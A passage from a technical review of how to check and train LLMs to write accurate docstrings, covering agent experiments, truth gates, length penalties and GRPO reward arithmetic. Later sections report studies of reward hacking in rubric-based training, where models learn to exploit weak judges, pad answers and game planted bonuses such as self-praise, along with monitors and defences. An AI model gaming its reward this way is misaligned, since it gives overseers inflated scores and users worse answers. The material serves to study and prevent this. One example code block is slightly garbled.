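When the agents could read the source, the gain disappeared. In the next table, a task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass. The short descriptions are about 80 words long.

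| Tasks | Model | Issue only | With short description | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 from Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 from Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 16 | – |
| 43 involving several files | Qwen 3.6 | 14 | – | 11 |
| 58 from several projects | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 29 | – |

In the largest comparison, the short description led the agent to solve one task it otherwise failed and to fail five it otherwise solved, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 1, so a large benefit on tasks like these is unlikely. Arman and Molybog tried the full description in two settings, and it did worst in both. They report that it sometimes prompted the agent to rewrite a whole file that needed only a small edit.

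The researchers' check that their setup could detect a benefit isn't convincing. Agents with retrieved notes from past tasks resolved 15 of 29 tasks, compared with 14 without them. The researchers count this one-task difference as evidence that the setup can detect an effect, but treat a difference of the same size in favour of short descriptions as no effect.

Other studies support the null result, though they tested context files, which give agents an overview of a repository and instructions for working in it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files with four agents on 438 tasks. Generated files did not significantly change the success rate and raised costs by 20% or more. Files written by developers did significantly better than generated ones, but not significantly better than no file. File length had no significant effect either.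 *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports no detectable improvement in correctness across three Python repositories, although its sample was small enough that the study could have missed a gain of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points.

SWD-Bench seems to point the other way. SWE-Agent, an agent that fixes reported issues, solved 25 of 57 issues (43.86%) from the code alone and 30 (52.63%) when it also had RepoAgent's documentation. Even if those 30 included all 25 it had solved from the code alone, a paired test would give p = 0.06. The documentation covered the whole repository and helped the agent find the right files, whereas Arman and Molybog's described only the file that needed changing. Help with finding files could therefore explain the difference if it is real, but the five extra issues could also be due to chance.

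### Intent and contracts

When documentation contained something the source lacked, it did help agents that could see the source. In three small programs that Arman and Molybog wrote for the purpose, the description stated a contract (a rule the code should respect) that the code did not enforce.

One program controls access with an `is_allowed` method that goes through a list of rules in the order supplied and returns the first match. According to the description, rules with higher priority should come first, and a rule that denies access should override one that allows it when their priorities are equal. The agent had to add a `resolve` method that followed this contract. It failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The other two programs gave the same result. A description that only restated readable code made no difference.

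The researchers then replaced their description with documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that documents repositories for coding agents. Its documentation correctly described the program as processing rules in input order and ignoring priority. The agent still failed all four attempts, as it had with no documentation. With the description that included the contract, it succeeded four times.

A faithfulness reward based only on the code would rank OpenWiki's statement above the docstring, which is the wrong order for this task. OpenWiki's statement matches the code. The docstring's "Rules apply in order of priority" contradicts the code if it describes `is_allowed`, and can't be checked against the code if it describes the intended policy. The docstring should make clear which one it describes.

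A related problem is that the optimised description prompt includes an instruction to avoid "conceptual overviews, design rationale, or code comments". That makes sense for rebuilding code, but it discourages the kind of information that helped in the access-control task.

If a claim follows entirely from visible code, a checker can verify it, but a capable reader of that code could also have worked it out. Claim 6 about `fetch` could tell such a reader something new, but a checker can't verify it from the function. Arman and Molybog acknowledge that a fully faithful description of visible, correct code is redundant by construction.

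The tension is weaker for ordinary users of docstrings. Most callers don't want to read the body of `fetch`, and some can't because they have only a compiled library. The statement "`retries` is the total number of attempts" can be checked against the code and is still useful to them. The experiments with agents mostly measure whether documentation helps someone who will read the relevant code anyway, so they don't measure the time it saves these callers.

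The researchers wrote the access-control programs so that the contract would be essential and missing from the code. The programs show that such documentation can make the difference between failure and success, but not how often real projects have such contracts.

### Documenting faulty code

The access-control program behaves differently from the stated policy, so it might simply have a bug. An accurate description can help someone find such a bug. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) proposes translating generated code into plain language so that users can compare it with what they wanted. Users could recognise 85.9% to 90.5% of the bugs visible in such descriptions from the wrong line and a few lines around it. One such bug is silently returning a fallback value instead of reporting an error.

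This works because the user knows what the program should do. A stranger who reads the same sentence in a published docstring may take it for the intended design. If the maintainers of `fetch` meant `retries` to exclude the first attempt, "Total number of attempts" would accurately describe a bug. The description would help callers today but become false as soon as someone fixed the code.

A writing model may also describe what the code should do. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (*Seeking Specifications*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to write formal specifications for C programs, some with deliberate bugs. They report that it almost always noticed the bugs and specified the intended behaviour, even without further context. Many of the programs were textbook algorithms such as binary search, whose purpose is obvious from the code. The intended meaning of `retries` is harder to infer because libraries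 use both conventions.

Describing the intended behaviour helps find bugs, but it misleads readers if the docstring doesn't warn them that the code behaves differently. If the code counts the first attempt in `retries` and the model wrote that it doesn't, callers would get one request fewer than they expected. The safest approach is to describe what the code does now in the docstring and report a suspected bug to the maintainers separately.

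Incidental behaviour causes a milder version of this problem. Nobody may have planned for `fetch` to return `None` when `retries` is 0, for example. A docstring could deal with this in several ways:

| Wording | Does the code support it? | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns None if `retries` is 0." | Yes | Callers can rely on this result |
| "`retries` must be at least 1." | The code doesn't enforce it | Zero is a mistake |
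| "Use at least 1 for `retries`. Currently, 0 returns None without sending a request." | Only the second sentence | Zero is unsupported, and the result may change |

A judge that sees only the code would prefer the first wording, because it can verify every word. Callers might then depend on `None`, and the maintainers couldn't replace it with an error without breaking those callers' programs. If the maintainers never meant to support zero, the third wording is the most useful.

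In its published example, BFinder lists the behaviour "Returns the same singleton array instance every time" for a method that returns an empty array. The code would look the same whether this is a promise that callers may compare the arrays by identity or just a way to save memory.

### Evidence from outside the function

Deciding what the maintainers promised requires other evidence. For `fetch`, it could come from several places:

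| Evidence | What it could show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written by maintainers | Whether `retries=1` should allow one request or two | The author may have copied the code's current behaviour |
| Code that calls `fetch` | Whether callers catch `TimeoutError` or check for `None` | Callers may share the docstring's mistake |
| Issue threads and commit messages | Why someone added retries, or whether a retry ever duplicated an order | Plans change, and some proposals fail |
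| Maintainers | Which behaviour they intend to support | They may disagree or not remember |

Tests generated from the code, such as METAMON's, don't belong in this table because they record what the code does, not what anyone wanted it to do.

Sources can also conflict. If a test checks for one request, someone asked for two in an old issue, and half the callers are written for two, counting the sources on each side won't show which is right. A maintainer's recent decision should normally outweigh a user's old comment. But fixing a bug could break callers that rely on the current behaviour, so the maintainer may decide to keep the bug and document it.

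Some questions need evidence that even the maintainers don't have. For claim 6, the server's documentation or a test against a safe copy of the server would show whether a repeated request places a second order.

An evaluator can identify the claims that need such evidence before looking for it. Zhang and colleagues had a model label every claim in their reference answers for code-based questions as verifiable from the code, partly verifiable, or dependent on documentation. They deleted the last group because they wanted questions that code could answer. An evaluator judging a docstring would do better to send those claims to a person or program that can search the tests, callers and discussions.

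The reasons given in SWD-Bench's feature descriptions come from commit messages and linked issues, so a question about those reasons can have a reference answer even when the code doesn't state them. A project with terse commit messages would offer much less to check against.

The writing model needs access to the same records. If it sees only the source file, even a correct warning about idempotent requests is a guess, and rewarding it would teach the model to make other guesses, including wrong ones.

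## Combining the checks into a training reward

After the checks, a draft docstring may have a parser's report, a judge's verdicts on its claims, test results and a few claims that need outside evidence. The training algorithm uses one number per draft, so the evaluator has to combine these results. How it combines them can determine whether a thorough but false docstring scores higher than a brief but true one.

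### Cheapest checks first

The checks differ greatly in cost, and an evaluator would usually apply them in this order:

1. Parse: comparing names takes a program a fraction of a second.
2. Read: a judge needs at least one model call per draft.
3. Run: tests need a model to write them and a working environment.
4. Rebuild: a model has to write new code, which the evaluator then has to test.

If one confirmed error reduces a draft's reward to zero, the evaluator can stop at the first one it finds. The parser would find the `backoff` error in the original `fetch` docstring, so the evaluator could assign a reward of zero without a model call. However, a draft with one error then scores the same as a draft with three, so the model being trained gets no credit for fixing two of them.

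### Sums and gates

A weighted sum lets a draft make up for a failure on one criterion with successes on others. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used one to train small models to write cleaner Python:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes. The quality score is $1/(1+W)$, where $W$ is the sum of the problems that several linters find, weighted by severity. With one medium problem, $W$ is 2.5 and the quality score is about 0.29. If the formula applies to the program as a whole, a program that passes every test but has one such problem earns 0.64, less than the 0.70 earned by a program that fails every test but has no detected problems.

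Two of the three models in the study did slightly or clearly better on tests with the quality reward than without it. For the third, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the quality score rose from 0.791 to 0.864, but the test score fell from 0.305 to 0.217. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer does not account for this result.

A gate prevents the trade. Under a gate, the secondary score counts only if the draft passes the main check. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they write a program:

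$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The test reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A separate reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ removes that score unless every test passes. A correctly formatted program therefore earns at most 1 if it is wrong and at least 2 if it is right. Without the indicator, a wrong program whose reasoning scored 1 would earn 2, the same as a correct program whose reasoning scored 0.

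With plain addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the model's coding performance stagnated. This is reward exploitation, in which the training score rises without a matching rise in real quality. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate over the first 500 steps. In the full run, the model trained with the gated reward averaged 58.5% across the coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on tests and format alone.

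The equivalent rule for documentation is to count style and completeness only if the evaluator finds no false claim. DoGBench's cap is milder because a draft with a critical error can still keep up to 60 points. But ReCode's result depends on a gate that is rarely wrong, and a model judge reading a docstring is wrong more often than unit tests are for code.

### Charging for length

Neither a sum nor a gate makes extra words cost anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, put a price on them when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the long histories that AI agents accumulate. For each summary $S$, the reward is

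$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $|S|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ is the longest length allowed and $\lambda$ sets the price. $Q$ comes from a kind of round trip. A program hides about half of the original history, another model fills in the hidden parts with the help of the summary, and a judge scores how much of the content the model recovered and how much of its text the original supports. The model that fills the gaps never changes during training, so it cannot develop a private language with the summariser.

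An agent resolved 59% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified when it worked from the trained model's summaries, compared with 51% when it used summaries from the same small model without training. The trained model's summaries were slightly longer relative to the histories. The length penalty evidently still allowed useful detail, although this comparison tests the whole reward and can't isolate the penalty's effect.

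### How the reward becomes a push

GRPO, the training method in all of these studies, converts the rewards for a group of drafts into relative scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of draft $i$, $G$ is the number of drafts in the group, and $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely and drafts with a negative advantage less likely.

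Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. When all drafts get the same reward, every advantage is zero. A strict gate risks this because every draft may fail. For example, if each of 16 drafts has an independent 5% chance of passing, all 16 fail about 44% of the time.

Robeyns and Aitchison's version, the usual one, also gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a draft the same advantage. If the original `fetch` docstring gets a negative advantage, its correct entry for `timeout` becomes less likely along with its false entry for `retries`. A claim-by-claim judge identifies which sentence was wrong, but the evaluator loses that information when it adds up the score.

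### Three drafts for `fetch`

The first draft in this example is the original flawed docstring, which has 41 words. The second is short and correct, with 25 words:

```python
"""Fetch the URL and return the response.

Makes at most `retries` attempts, each limited to `timeout` seconds.
Raises TimeoutError if the last one times out.
"""
```

The third begins with the same text and adds 50 words that restate it:

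```python
"""
Args:
    url: URL to fetch.
    retries: Maximum number of attempts.
    timeout: Time limit for each attempt, in seconds.
"""
```

Returns:
    The response that the function returns after successfully
    fetching the URL.

Raises:
    TimeoutError: If the last attempt that the function makes times out.
"""
```

Some maintainers would want these entries because they fit a standard layout. In this example, they count as padding because they add no information about the function.

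Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth 0.2 each, all of which ask only whether something is present:

| Criterion | Flawed | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a summary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has an "Args" section | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States what the function returns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States what happens when attempts fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises callers when to use the function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Presence score** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

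The flawed draft earns a point for describing what happens on failure, even though its answer, `None`, is wrong. It earns another for its unchecked advice about idempotent requests.

Let $q$ be the presence score, $n$ the number of words, and $T$ the gate, which is 0 if the evaluator finds a false claim and 1 otherwise. The gated reward is $Tq$. With a length cost of 0.6 for every 100 words, it becomes

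$$r = T\left(q - 0.6\,\frac{n}{100}\right)$$

The table gives each reward with its advantage in brackets. The standard deviation divides by three, the number of drafts.

| Reward | Flawed | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence only | 1.00 (+1.22) | 0.60 (−1.22) | 0.80 (0.00) |
| Truth gate | 0.00 (−1.37) | 0.60 (+0.39) | 0.80 (+0.98) |
| Truth gate and length cost | 0.00 (−1.38) | 0.45 (+0.95) | 0.35 (+0.43) |

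If the reward checked only for presence, training would favour the docstring that misleads callers and discourage the short correct one. Adding the gate ranks the short docstring above the misleading one, but ranks the padded one first. Only the last version of the reward ranks the short docstring highest.

Even then, the padded draft has a positive advantage, because the flawed draft lowers the group's average. Once the model stops writing false drafts and a group contains only the two correct ones, the short draft gets +1 and the padded one −1. In a group of two, the advantages always take these values if the rewards differ, however slightly. When every draft passes the gate, minor differences in style or length can therefore dominate the training.

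The length penalty also needs to be set carefully. If it is below 0.4 per 100 words, the padded draft still scores higher. At 0.6, adding a fact that satisfies a 0.2 criterion raises the reward if it takes no more than 33 words, but adding a fact that no criterion mentions always lowers it. None of the five criteria covers the waits between attempts, so the model would learn to leave them out. A correct draft with a presence score of 0.8 would also fall below zero at 134 words and rank behind a false one. Setting a small positive minimum reward for drafts that pass the gate would prevent this.

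### When the gate is wrong

Suppose the judge treats the missing "Args" entry for `url` as a contradiction, the kind of mistake that accounted for most of the plain judge's objections in the DocPrism study. The short draft then fails the gate and the padded one passes:

| Reward | Flawed | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and length cost, with the false alarm | 0.00 (−0.71) | 0.00 (−0.71) | 0.35 (+1.41) |

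The correct short docstring now gets the same training signal as the one with three false claims, and training reinforces only the padded docstring. If the judge makes this mistake regularly, the model will learn to restate every parameter.

Random false alarms, like random test failures, favour docstrings with fewer claims, even without a length penalty. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a correct docstring with 6 claims passes the gate 74% of the time, and one with 12 claims passes 54% of the time.

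Deducting a fixed amount for each objection is less severe than the gate. With a deduction of 0.3 and the same length penalty, the flawed draft scores −0.15 because of its three errors. The false alarm lowers the short draft from 0.45 to 0.15, so it loses first place to the padded draft but still beats the flawed one. However, a long draft could again score enough elsewhere to offset an error.

A sensible reward would apply the gate only to errors that the evaluator can confirm, such as a name missing from a fully parsed signature or a test failure that survives a second check. A judge's unconfirmed objections could lead to a smaller deduction, and claims that the evaluator can't verify or refute from the code should not trigger the gate.

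### A rubric that made answers worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how these problems develop over a full training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to answer medical questions in some runs and science questions in others, with a separate rubric for each question.

They compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

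To measure exploitation, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

In 36% of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. With `fetch`, for example, a judge might accept a docstring that mentions only the waiting as meeting the criterion "states that the function waits, and that the wait doubles".

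Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that the weak judge's run had gone wrong. The run's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Based on the published scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper gives 25%. The strong judge's run finished at 0.316.

A better judge didn't fix everything. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the final model with the untrained one. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show where the answers had changed:

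| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These figures come from medicine only. The science run with the strong judge was the mildest case, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one.

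The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

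The drop in factual correctness may come mostly from answers making more claims. As answers satisfied more of their rubrics over training, they tended to contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. The rating scale counts errors, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate scores lower. The rubric-free judges also had instructions to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but the 78.4% is partly a result of it.

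The evidence that presence criteria caused the decline is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric for comparison, and they ran each configuration only once.

### What this means for docstrings

Part of the result also applies to documentation, because it follows from arithmetic. If every criterion gives credit for a statement and none takes credit away, adding text can raise the score but never lower it, even when the criteria are well written. Nearly half of the weight in the medical rubrics was on criteria that name a specific fact, much like "states that `retries` is the total number of attempts". A draft that gets this fact wrong earns no credit on that criterion, but a false claim about something else doesn't affect the credit it earns there.

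The size of the effect is conjecture. A small model answering medical questions has to rely on memory, while a model documenting `fetch` has the function in its prompt. Parsers and tests can also catch errors in a docstring, while medical advice has no comparable checks. Both differences suggest that accuracy would fall less for documentation. But access to the code doesn't guarantee accuracy. The agents in the DoGBench audit had the whole repository and still misdescribed something real in over a third of their edits.

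The loss of conciseness seems more likely to recur, because a docstring has many places for true but useless text, and all of it will pass a check against the code.

### Defences and their measured effects

Using a stronger judge has the clearest benefit. In the same study, it cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A stronger judge also costs more to run on each of the thousands of drafts.

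Stopping training earlier can help, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. With the weak judge, it kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped moving towards what the rubric describes. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a faulty rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking while the answers became worse than the untrained model's by the rubric-free ratings.

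Another defence is to change the rubric at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time they score a group of drafts, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. They score all drafts in a group on the same remaining criteria.

They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers to separate test questions. Ignoring half of the criteria in the later part of training raised the largest model's average from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Some smaller models gained less or nothing, and ignoring 60% was slightly worse than ignoring none.

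Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest model's science score fell 16.4 points with half of the criteria ignored, from a peak of 69.8 to about 53, and 21.5 points with the full rubric, from a peak of 67.5 to about 46. Both runs peaked near step 200, so keeping the version from that step would have helped far more than dropout did, though finding it requires regular grading by the stronger judge.

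Overlapping criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the scores further. For documentation, it would make sense to drop only criteria for completeness and style, because `backoff` would go unpenalized on any step where the evaluator dropped the check for invented names. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a split.

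Researchers can also plant a weakness in the judge and watch whether the model finds it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for this, called CHERRL, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a bonus to the normal reward whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout or self-praise. Because the researchers know which feature earns the bonus, they can see when the model starts to exploit it.

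A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The model found a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good answers. A documentation model might therefore quickly learn that a judge rewards long "Args" sections, since good docstrings often have them.

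Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late answers, and reports when exploitation began. It sees neither the bonus nor the separate scores. The better version identified the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps, while two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent only reports the problem, so someone still has to correct the reward.

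Penalties for errors seem the most direct response to a rubric full of presence criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues only name them as a next step. For training, the way a penalty is expressed matters less than how heavy it is compared with the rewards for saying more. An evaluator can give 3 points to a draft that names no invented parameter, or subtract 3 from a draft that names one. The two scores differ by the same 3 points for every draft, and subtracting the group average removes that difference. In the first rubric for `fetch`, an empty docstring would therefore keep its lead over the flawed one in either form. DoGBench's rule that a score can't fall below zero would turn that lead into a tie.

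New kinds of error may also appear as the model changes, so a fixed list of penalties can become outdated. An evaluator could add criteria during training, but Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the model together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift.

The remaining defence is to have people review outputs that played no part in training. Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators 159 pairs of programs for held-out problems, without revealing which model had written which. The annotators preferred the program from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of pairs, which is good evidence that this reward improved something people value. Reviewers of docstrings would need to see the code as well, because a false entry for `retries` reads as well as a true one. Ideally, they would also have the results of a check that the reward doesn't use, such as document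 tests if training relied on parsing and reading.

### Training runs that involve documentation

There is little direct evidence about training on documentation rewards. It comes mainly from the early systems that rewarded word overlap and from BatCoder, whose main results measure how well the model writes code.

Robeyns and Aitchison's quality score includes a penalty for missing docstrings, which comes from the linter Pylint. None of the checks they list compares a docstring's content with the code, so the false `fetch` docstring would avoid the penalty just as a correct one would. The penalty may also have had little effect. In the four pairs of programs printed in the paper, none of the functions from the model trained for quality has a docstring.

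None of these runs trained a model to write docstrings with a rubric whose criteria a program or judge checked against the code. Such a run may exist elsewhere, but here the evidence for a truth gate comes from code generation, the evidence for a length penalty from agent summaries, and the warning about presence criteria from medicine and science. A direct test would train the same model under each of the three rewards in the `fetch` example, then compare the resulting docstrings for unseen functions using document tests and human readers.
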